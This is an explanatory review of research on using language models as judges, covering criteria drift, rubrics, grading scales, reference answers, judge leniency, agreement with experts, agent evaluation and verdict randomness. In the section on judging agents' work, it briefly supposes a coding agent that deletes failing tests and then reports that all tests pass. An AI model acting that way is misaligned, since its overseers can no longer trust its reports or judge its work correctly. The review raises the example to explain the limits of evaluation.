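Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave eight data scientists and engineers a tool called EvaluLLM and asked them to find out which of several models wrote the best news headlines. Participants described what they wanted in an empty text box, and a model judge used the description to compare the headlines in pairs. The participants could then choose the best headlines themselves, without seeing which model had written them, and check how often the judge agreed with them.

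Most participants knew how to lay out criteria, typically giving each one a name, a definition and a score. They had difficulty deciding what to put in them, and several wanted templates to start from. One participant said it was hard to put the criteria in terms the model would understand and to work out "what it means for a title to be good". Another struggled because the tool required criteria before it showed any headlines. Participants tended to begin with more objective qualities such as accuracy and consider style later, so they expected to revise their criteria several times. The interviews don't show whether these revisions would have improved the judge's choices.

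#### The EvalGen study

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed people revising their criteria while using EvalGen, a tool the team built to help users create automatic checks for a model's outputs. GPT-4 reads the user's prompt and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. It then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as a prompt for a model judge that answers true or false. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades. A final report card shows how many bad outputs the checks catch and how many good ones they wrongly reject.

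Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. The researchers supplied the task and 100 tweets. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to extract up to three well-known people or other entities from each tweet, excluding hashtags, and describe each entity in one sentence. Six participants began by letting the tool suggest criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded some outputs before looking at any criteria.

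People needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria through the grading itself. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes "criteria drift" and observed two kinds, each in five of the nine participants.

People added criteria when they came across a new type of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, and at first they rejected any output with an exception. After seeing how often exceptions occurred, both wanted to change the rule to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them also marked outputs as bad without believing they were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

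People can interpret a short criterion differently, as the rule about hashtags shows. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether, while another wanted it to extract Nike without the hash sign. The tool gave both participants the same code, which only looked for the hash sign, so it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. More grading would not have helped the first participant, because every candidate check was based on the same misreading of the rule.

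At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the checks aligned with their grades. Ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

Participants wanted code to check things like format and length, and model judges to check qualities that are hard to define. But five of them found the model-based checks harder to trust, because they could read and correct code more easily than they could correct a judge's prompt. Their greater trust in code isn't evidence that it was more accurate, and participants found its mistakes more obvious.

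A separate test measured how well the tool's checks worked on two other tasks, given 16 graded outputs from each. On notes extracted from medical conversations, the checks caught 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly rejected 10% of the good ones. On product descriptions, they caught 73% and wrongly rejected 39%. An earlier system that chose criteria without human help had the same results on the medical notes. On product descriptions, it wrongly rejected the same share of good outputs but caught only 49% of the bad ones. Letting a person choose the criteria therefore helped only with the product descriptions, and the checks still made many mistakes on both tasks.

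The user study was small, and all participants were experienced developers. Most worked on the same unfamiliar task for less than an hour, and none used their checks in a real product. Participants also couldn't add criteria in the tool while grading, which may have made drift more frustrating. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, since people adapted them to the outputs they happened to see, but the sessions were too short to test this.

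If criteria drift is common, a person may grade the first 20 outputs by one standard and the last 20 by another. A judge can't match both standards, which makes it harder to evaluate judges by comparing them with human labels.

### Do rubrics close the gap?

The usual advice is to tell the judge what to look for. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) contrasts a prompt that only asks whether A or B is better with one that asks for scores on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness. It recommends the second, but only as an illustration, and doesn't test the two against each other. The four criteria would also suit almost any email, and a judge given only those criteria wouldn't know that the shop allows 30 days for returns.

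Cao and colleagues tested rubrics under favourable conditions. For each of 17 datasets, they used between 463 and 3,361 labelled comparisons to find the six qualities that best predicted which response the labels preferred. They then gave judges these six qualities as a rubric. They also tried keeping the judges' verdicts on the six qualities and calculating the overall choice with weights fitted to the labels. The table shows how often four judges agreed with labels that the researchers had held back:

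| Judge | No rubric | Rubric with six criteria | Same six criteria, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

The rubric helped every judge, by one to three percentage points. Setting the weights as well added about two more points for three of the four judges. But even with the right criteria and fitted weights, the judges disagreed with the labels on more than a quarter of the pairs. Some labels are probably noisy, and fixed weights can't account for detail mattering more for some questions than for others.

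#### Checklists and separate scores

A checklist turns criteria into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the email give 30 days for returns?" *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judge models with checklists that GPT-4o wrote in six different ways. On 885 pairs of answers, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. Several judges did best when they used a checklist only for pairs on which their repeated verdicts had been inconsistent. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist.

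When the same judges graded single answers from 1 to 5, using checklists selectively made no significant difference in any of the 48 cases. No way of writing checklists was best for every judge. Many checklist items that didn't help predict the human grades still resembled criteria that people had written themselves, so Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that some of the inconsistency came from the human grades.

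Splitting quality into separate criteria doesn't reliably bring a model's judgments closer to people's. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared rubrics that ask for one overall judgment with rubrics that score each criterion separately, on student essays and on answers to instructions. Examples and extra context tended to raise agreement with people, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it. The effects depended on which model was judging. When the models scored word choice in one set of essays, adding examples and context raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with people from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.55 to 0.51.

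Rubrics can do worse than a single overall judgment when the judge scores each answer alone and a program then compares the totals. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested methods of predicting which of two pieces of code people preferred. One method that scored the answers separately was right 47.5% of the time when it weighted all criteria equally, and the best version of another was right 55.0% of the time. Both did worse than asking for an overall verdict. A method that compared the two answers directly on each criterion reached 66.3%, but it also discarded criteria whose verdicts depended on the order of the answers and added guidance based on human preferences, so direct comparison alone doesn't explain the gain.

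*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in legal work, using rubrics written by experts. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 30 legal tasks under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects. Fifty-one lawyers either scored the answers with a rubric or chose the better answer in each pair. They chose the answer of higher intended quality in 66.9% of pairs, but the rubric scores put it ahead in only 54.2%, with ties counted as half. All eight model judges also did better when they compared answers directly. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, favored the answer of higher intended quality in 89.0% of pairs by direct comparison and 46.5% with rubrics.

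However, the answer meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones and asked some of the lawyers to choose again. They chose the excellent answers 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. This makes the advantage of direct comparison much less certain, though it doesn't prove that the lawyers were rewarding only length, since longer legal answers may contain more useful analysis. The researchers repeated the test only with lawyers, so it's unclear how much length contributed to the models' results.

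Even reasonable criteria can produce the wrong ranking when their points are added up, as happened when GPT-5.4 used the legal rubrics. On average, it gave intermediate answers 9.4 points for their merits and excellent ones 10.3. But the rubrics also deducted points for errors and irrelevant material. These deductions averaged 1.9 points for intermediate answers and 3.0 for excellent ones, perhaps because there is more to criticize in longer answers. This put intermediate answers slightly ahead, at 7.5 points to 7.3. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%.

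#### Clearer rubrics and unwritten rules

When several judges disagree about a criterion, unclear wording may be the cause. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5. They had Opus 5.5 clarify the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most, without using any human grades.

On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale similar to kappa, but their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change (the estimated difference was −0.007). On medical conversations and chatbot replies, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards the researchers had set in advance. Clarifying random parts of the rubric produced slightly better agreement with people than clarifying the disputed parts, though the difference could be due to chance. The revisions made the judges' interpretations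 more alike, but without human input there was no reason for the shared interpretation to be the one people had in mind.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used seven collections with graded criteria to compare three inexpensive language models and a classifier built for this kind of grading. In every collection, these four judges agreed with each other more than with the human grades. On essays by English learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people. In six of the seven collections, all four judges were stricter on average than the people.

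Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated rating conventions could produce this pattern. For example, people who grade learners' essays may share a sense of what deserves a 3, even if the written description of a 3 sounds more demanding. But the model judges read rubrics adapted by the researchers, while the human raters had the original instructions, so some of the gap may come from the adapted text.

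A rubric can also make a judge overlook things. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that a list of criteria lets a judge ignore everything else, and that each added criterion adds ways for the criteria to interfere with one another. If the shop owner's rubric covers only the returns deadline, the photograph and the 120-word limit, an email that blames the customer for the broken shade could get full marks.

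A rubric probably helps the owner most when it supplies facts and priorities the judge would otherwise lack, such as the 30-day deadline. The experiments give less reason to expect much from a long list of general virtues or having a model polish the wording.

### Does the grading scale matter?

A rubric usually comes with a scale, which most people choose out of habit. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use decimals on all three scales, so 3.5 out of 5 meant the same as 7 out of 10. If the scale made no difference, the scores would match once converted to a common range.

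Each model's scores were largely consistent across scales for tasks with fairly clear answers, such as rating how similar two sentences are, but much less consistent for open-ended chatbot answers and summaries. Li and colleagues measured agreement between models and people with a coefficient that, unlike correlation, falls when one side scores consistently higher than the other. Across all tasks combined, agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale.

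These results don't establish 0 to 5 as the best scale in general, because the human comparison had only 25 items from each of six benchmarks and the best scale varied between them. Finer scales weren't always worse, since 0 to 100 did better than 0 to 10. It is safer to conclude that scores collected on different scales aren't interchangeable, and a pass mark of 7 out of 10 may not select the same emails as 3.5 out of 5.

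The numbers on a rating scale can influence a verdict even when the rubric defines each one. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) kept the description of every level but reversed the numbering, so that 1 might mark the best answers instead of 5. The researchers then converted the verdicts back to the original numbering, so a judge that followed only the descriptions would have given the same results. To account for randomness, they also ran each judge twice with the original numbering, and the two runs agreed between 64% and 98% of the time. Reversing the numbers usually changed the verdicts more than repeating the run did. These judges had evidently learned that a high number means a good answer, and the written definitions only partly overrode this.

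### Judging for one user

Even a well-written rubric can describe the wrong person's preferences. Cao and colleagues showed seven people 21 pairs of responses on which models had disagreed. Any two people agreed on which response had more of a given quality 93% of the time, but on which was better only 58% of the time. People, like models, can see the same differences and still choose differently. The researchers selected the pairs and qualities by hand, so these figures don't describe ordinary outputs. Preferences also differed between datasets, as preferred responses tended to be longer in one and shorter in another.

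One way to adapt a judge to a user is to tell it what the user values. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3 models of several sizes. Each prompt stated a criterion that favoured either the response most people preferred or the other one. The judges could follow both kinds of criteria, but they were consistently less accurate when the criterion went against the majority. The study attributes this to a bias towards majority preferences that the models acquired in training.

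Users with unusual taste therefore have more need to describe it than users with average taste, but describing it helps them less. When the shop owner asks for short, dry emails, the judge may still favor the warm, thorough draft that most customers would choose.

Another approach is to learn from past choices how much weight to give each quality, as *JudgeProfile* does with its fitted weights. With all 87 qualities and all the training labels from each dataset, average agreement with the held-back labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one dataset with very predictable labels reduced the average gain from 5.5 to 4 percentage points.

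A user would rarely have this many labelled comparisons, so the results with fewer labels are more relevant. With 256 labels from each dataset, the four judges in that test gained between 1.7 and 4.1 points. With 32 labels, two improved and two got slightly worse.

These weights describe datasets, most of which combine many people's choices. Neither study tested how well a judge could predict one person's next choice from that person's profile or history. One person's choices might be easier to learn from than a crowd's, because they would reflect a single taste. But that taste may change while the person is making the choices, as it did for the people who graded tweets, and the judge would then learn an outdated standard from the early labels.

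## Can judges recognise correct and useful work?

A customer who reads draft B of the lamp email can't tell that its 14-day deadline for returns is wrong. Because the draft is warm and well organized, the customer may well prefer it to a blunter one with the right deadline. Many preference votes come from readers who, like this customer, can see whether an answer is clear and friendly but can't check whether it's true.

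*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that crowd workers' preferences become a less reliable guide to correctness as questions get harder. Workers with limited time can't reliably check a proof or a long program, so they may pick the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. The paper proposes that judges consider first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then whether people would like its style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't try to answer the question. Any answer that gives Madrid should beat "Barcelona", even if it is clumsily worded.

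### Pairs with one correct answer

Tan and colleagues built their benchmark from hard questions with known answers, including college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program checked the answers. The researchers kept only the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and made 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Both answers in a pair come from the same model and are similar in style, so a judge has to choose between them mainly by their content.

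The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders. It scores a point if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. If its choice flips with the order, it scores nothing. GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% with one that told it to work out its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75%, and the later o3-mini scored 81% at its highest reasoning setting.

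Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, which is a little harsh. A judge that guessed separately for each order would be right both times on only 25% of pairs. To score 50% by guessing, it would have to pick an answer at random and keep it after the swap. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because the benchmark contains only questions on which it was inconsistent. When the researchers built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell from 64% to 45%.

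Scores had risen a long way by spring 2026, when Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on the same pairs:

| Judge | Released | Picked the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96% |

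GPT-4o's 67% doesn't show that it had improved since 2024, because the scoring rule changed. The old rule gave credit only when a judge was right in both orders. Norman and colleagues counted one verdict per pair, so a judge whose choice flips with the order still gets credit about half the time. If GPT-4o flips on a fifth of the pairs, it would score 57% under the old rule and 67% under the new one. The change matters much less for the best judges. Even if all of Claude Opus 4.6's mistakes came from flips, it would still be right in both orders on about 92% of pairs.

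The raw agreement figures for the two leaders, Opus and Gemini, may be slightly too high. With two equally common labels, 96% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.92, but Norman and colleagues report 0.88 for Opus and 0.84 for Gemini, so the percentages may leave out some verdicts. GPT-5.4 might have done better if the study had not limited extended reasoning.

### Can a judge check what it can't solve?

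Checking an answer ought to be easier than finding one, and a judge with two candidates can always guess. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models solve the JudgeBench questions themselves:

| Model | Solving, all questions | Judging, all questions | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 57% | 74% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 64% | 88% | 64% |
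| Llama 3.1 405B | 58% | 57% | 67% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 47% | 64% | 26% |

Overall, each model judged answers about as well as it solved problems. All four were better at judging in mathematics, perhaps because a wrong step is visible on the page. In coding, all four were better at solving, by 14 to 38 percentage points. Finding the one case where someone else's program fails can be harder than writing a program that works. The comparison covers only four models, and the two scores aren't quite on the same scale, because a judgement counted as correct only if the model was right with the answers shown in both orders.

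If judging an answer depends on being able to solve the question, Opus 4.6 scored 96% in 2026 partly because the questions had become easy. It was judging mistakes that GPT-4o made in 2024, on questions that had been public since then and may have been in Opus 4.6's training data. A judge may do much worse than 96% when it checks answers from a model as capable as itself, on questions that model often gets wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in this position when it judged its own answers.

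### When a reference answer helps

A judge with a reference answer only has to compare two texts instead of solving the problem, which is why a worked solution in the prompt sharply reduced GPT-4's mistakes in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test.

Judges are nearly perfect at comparing short factual answers with a known correct answer. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge given the correct answer in its prompt agreed with a human annotator on 98% of questions with a single answer and 99% of questions with several.

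Longer answers leave more room for dispute. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used a judge model to compare GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. The judge model and humans agreed on 88% of them. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge model rejected an answer that people accepted, often because the answer was consistent with the official one but less specific.

#### When the reference contradicts the judge

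Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow a reference answer that they would otherwise mark wrong. The researchers replaced the reference answers to factual questions with a different name or term, for example another goalkeeper in place of Gianluigi Buffon. For each question, they wrote one candidate answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The judges were told to grade against the reference, so a judge that followed this instruction would accept whichever candidate matched the reference it was given.

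Many judges didn't follow the reference answer when it had been replaced with a different one. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell by 60 points. Accuracy fell most when the reference and the candidate answer both contained the replacement, which means judges rejected answers that matched the reference. It hardly fell when the replacement matched the judge's own answer. Evidently the judges could do the task but relied on what they had learned in training instead of the reference. Adding more detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning to the prompt didn't solve the problem.

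Models trained to reason were reliably better. GPT-5 never lost three points or more. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering lost at most 14, while the ordinary version lost up to 49. Larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones.

Although a judge should arguably resist the false references substituted in this experiment, people often supply a reference because the right answer is specific to them or has changed recently. If most shops in the training data allow 14 days for returns, an older judge might mark the lamp shop's 30 days as a mistake, even with the shop's policy in the prompt.

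#### When the reference is wrong

A judge that follows its reference closely will do so even when the reference is wrong. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) shows this in adapting part of HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with physician-written criteria for grading a model's replies, for Japan. In a plain machine translation of a case about acute chest pain, a criterion worth nine points still required the reply to give a Brazilian ambulance number. None of 54 replies from 18 models met that criterion, but 48 did after doctors changed it to the Japanese number, and the grader applied the criterion correctly both times.

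In cases where the conversation hadn't changed, 17.7% of the verdicts on reworded criteria flipped, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated its work on unchanged criteria. Average scores rose by less than three points out of 100 and the order of the models stayed mostly the same, so the rankings hardly showed the problem.

More than a third of the faults that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics rather than the translation. One rubric deducted eight points for giving first-aid instructions that a patient should follow, and another both rewarded and penalized the advice to stop taking a medication.

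### Judges that accept bad work

The percentages so far combine two kinds of mistake, rejecting good work and accepting bad work. Two rates keep them apart:

True positive rate (TPR) = good outputs accepted / all good outputs

True negative rate (TNR) = bad outputs rejected / all bad outputs

The legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* was strict, with a true positive rate of 85% and a true negative rate of 97%. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore found that judges were lenient. They collected 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and had 14 models write feedback on the mistakes. Each model then judged the validity of every piece of feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling the five sets that were new for this study took about 200 hours.

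Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

Ordinary accuracy can hide a judge's failure to reject invalid work. Suppose 925 of 1,000 comments are valid and 75 are not, about the proportion in the study. A judge with a true positive rate of 96% and a true negative rate of 25% accepts 888 of the valid comments and rejects 19 of the invalid ones, so it is right on 907, or 91%. A judge that accepted every comment without reading it would be right on 92.5%. A summary from the same university group, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, calls this tendency to accept invalid work rubber-stamping.

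The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. The task is also harder than it looks, because a judge has to work out what the student was trying to do, what the code does, and whether the comment describes the difference. Without a reference answer, a judge can easily mistake a plausible comment for a valid one. The legal judge had the official answer, which probably explains much of the difference in strictness.

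#### Voting

One remedy is to ask several judges. Jain and colleagues used 14 judges to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, then compared the estimates with human labels. The worst estimate by any single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points, while the worst by majority vote was off by 14.8. Much of the remaining error came from replies that the researchers' program couldn't read. After they repaired most of these, the worst error under majority vote fell to 4.8 points.

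Giving a minority of judges a veto worked better. A comment counted as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid, and the worst error was 2.8 points. But the veto caught only 31% of the invalid comments. More than a quarter of them got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught those.

Choosing judges by how well they agree with each other has the same limit. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screen judges for a dental hygiene tutor partly by whether their scores resemble those of two commercial models. This can expose a judge with missing scores or an odd pattern of flags before experts spend time on it, but the researchers warn that judges with a shared bias would pass.

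#### Correcting the total

If the two rates are known, it's possible to correct a judge's overall figure without improving the judge. Let g be the true share of good outputs. The share that the judge accepts, P, consists of the good outputs it accepts and the bad ones it misses:

P = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for g gives

g = (P + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

The judge in the example accepted 94.4% of the comments. The formula gives (0.944 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.92, which is the true share. Because the denominator is 0.21, an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate shifts the estimate by almost five percentage points. If a judge accepted good and bad work equally often, the denominator would be zero and its verdicts would give no information about the true share.

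Jain and colleagues reduce this fragility by fitting all the judges at once. Each of 14 models serves as both writer and judge, which gives 196 acceptance rates. From these they estimate 42 values: the share of each writer's feedback that is valid, and two rates for each judge. The fitting procedure searches for values that reproduce the acceptance rates and penalizes departures from the human labels, most heavily for errors in the true negative rate.

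The procedure needs human labels. Without any, its worst error averaged 15.8 points because it reproduced the judges' leniency. Labels for one model's feedback were enough to match the best voting rule. With labels for five models, its estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 points on average.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds because the six models performed so similarly. The experts accepted between 92.8% and 95.4% of the feedback from five of them, and 86.5% from the sixth. Ignoring the judges and guessing that each model would match the average of the other five would have given an error of 2.3 points. The correction does help, but a test with models of more varied quality would show its value better.

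The method also assumes that a judge makes mistakes at the same rate whichever model wrote the feedback. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach that includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs. Both methods correct only the overall estimate, so a school could learn that about 8% of a tutor's comments are wrong, but not which ones.

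### Do judges meet experts' standards?

Recognising a mistake in professional work often takes a specialist. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared a model judge's choices with those of ten registered dietitians on 25 questions about diet and ten clinical psychologists on 25 about mental health. Each question had two candidate answers. On overall preference, the judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%, where guessing would give 50%. In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reported that model grades for written answers differed substantially from those of the examining committee of Poland's National Appeal Chamber.

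A figure such as 64% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts agree, and experts can disagree a great deal. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that received 1, 7 and 8 points from three examiners and 5.5, 5.5 and 6 from three models. One examiner gave it 1 point because it left out the decisive section of the law. GPT-5.4 Pro also identified this omission but gave the essay 5.5. The models' scores were close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but each was at least a point away from every examiner's score. This is a single essay, but it shows that a judge can look accurate when compared with an average without resolving the experts' disagreement about what matters.

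#### HealthBench's grader

HealthBench provides a much larger comparison. Physicians marked whether models' replies met particular criteria, such as advising emergency care when it was needed, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the same. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses macro F1, which gives equal weight to both verdicts. For each verdict,

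F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

For the verdict "met", TP is the number of cases where both the grader and the physician chose "met", FP is the number where only the grader did, and FN is the number where only the physician did. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". The grader that always answers "met" has an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is only 0.44.

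GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the test on about a tenth of the cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as among physicians themselves. By this measure, GPT-4.1 grades about as well as a physician, though agreement is low for both.

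Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the physicians' disagreement, which occurred in 22.5% of the cases. Differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Most of the variation was specific to the individual case, and the physicians' likely specialties didn't explain it. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguous, but genuine uncertainty in medical knowledge had no such effect. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so fuller conversations would reduce disagreement somewhat, but most of it would remain.

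#### Newer graders

By November 2026, model graders seemed to have overtaken physicians. Hisada and colleagues tested nine grader configurations on 997 verdicts from their Japanese version of HealthBench:

| Grader | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without extended reasoning | 0.851 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default setting | 0.847 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without extended reasoning | 0.824 |
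| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 |
| Two physicians with each other | 0.756 |

The physicians' score in the last row isn't directly comparable with the models' scores. The models' scores measure agreement with final verdicts, which were set after a group that included physicians had discussed and settled every disagreement. The physicians' score measures agreement between two individuals before that discussion, so it is affected by both people's mistakes and unusual interpretations. A physician who had no part in setting the final verdicts would probably score higher than 0.756 against them. Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that the settled verdicts help explain the models' lead. The table supports the more modest conclusion that good model graders can apply detailed medical criteria about as well as individual doctors do.

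Extended reasoning didn't improve these grades, although it helped greatly on JudgeBench. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B did best with reasoning switched off. When physicians have already listed what a good reply must contain, the grader mostly has to check for those items, which takes less skill than working out the right medical advice.

Some researchers now use experts' scores to decide whether a grader is acceptable. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares its grader with three senior physicians on 159 items. The grader passes if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second condition can make a grader easier to approve when there is less evidence about it, because a smaller test produces a wider interval.

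### Judging agents' work

A growing share of the work people want judged comes from agents, which take a series of actions before producing a result. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents act as customers on the live websites of British banks and fashion retailers. One agent played a young professional looking for size 12 cotton trousers on sale. Each agent recorded its actions, thoughts and emotions, and a model used the record to recommend improvements to the site.

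Three doctoral students with experience in commercial engineering teams judged whether each of 43 of the recommendations was useful. Their agreement was only 0.38 (kappa) when they worked separately, and rose to 0.72 after they debated their verdicts and changed nine.

GPT-5.4 was too generous at first, accepting 43% of the recommendations that the experts considered useless. Its kappa with their majority verdict was 0.40, which rose to 0.48 when a sentence encouraging conservative judgments was added to the prompt. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. Chowdhury and colleagues take the experts' kappa of 0.72 as the ceiling and conclude that GPT-5.4 with the added sentence reached 67% of human agreement and GPT-5.5 reached 82%.

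How well the models compare with the experts depends heavily on the choice of ceiling. The experts reached 0.72 only after hearing each other's arguments, which the judge never did. Using their independent verdicts, at 0.38, makes both models look good but favours them unfairly, because a majority verdict after debate contains less noise than one person's first opinion. A fairer test would compare the judge with a fourth expert who also worked alone. With 43 items, the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is only two or three recommendations if the verdicts were roughly balanced, so it could easily be chance.

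The judge also had less information than the experts. It had screenshots from the agent's visit, while they could watch a recording, read the logs and open the website. This difference probably matters more as agents' tasks get longer. A coding agent might report that all tests pass after deleting the ones that failed, and a judge that reads only the report cannot detect this. The full record of actions would show the deletion, but the judge would have to find it among thousands of lines.

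Even the experts were predicting whether a change would improve a customer's experience. Chowdhury and colleagues implemented one recommendation as a case study, but left measuring the effects of such changes on real users to future work. A high kappa would show that the judge agrees with the experts' predictions, but those predictions could still be wrong.

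## Do order, length and style change the verdict?

The judge may choose a different email if the lamp shop owner asks the same question again, pastes draft B above draft A, or turns a paragraph into a bulleted list, although neither email has become better or worse. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google, which builds such models, issued guidance in October 2026 warning that judges can favour longer answers, react to the order of the options and give too much weight to grammar or formatting.

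### Asking the same question again

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so its verdict can change from one run to the next. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely next word.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. The pairs were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so this was a stress test. Yagubyan calculated a flip rate for each question:

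flip rate = 1 − (runs that gave the most common verdict / all runs)

If a judge picks draft B in 40 of 50 runs, its flip rate is 20%. The average was 13.6%, but few questions were close to it. The verdict never flipped on about a third of the questions, while 28% had a flip rate above 20%. One reasoning question reached 56%, which was possible because the judge could also call a tie and no verdict won a majority.

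Yagubyan concludes that about one verdict in seven would change if someone ran the judge again. The real figure is higher, because either run can be the unusual one. If a judge departs from its usual verdict in 20% of runs (a flip rate of 20%) and only two verdicts are possible, two runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

#### How many votes are enough?

Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces this randomness. If a judge picks draft B with probability p on each run, the chance that B wins at least two of three votes is

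p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When p = 0.8, three votes raise the chance from 80% to 90%, and eleven raise it to 99%. When p = 0.55, eleven votes raise it only to 63%.

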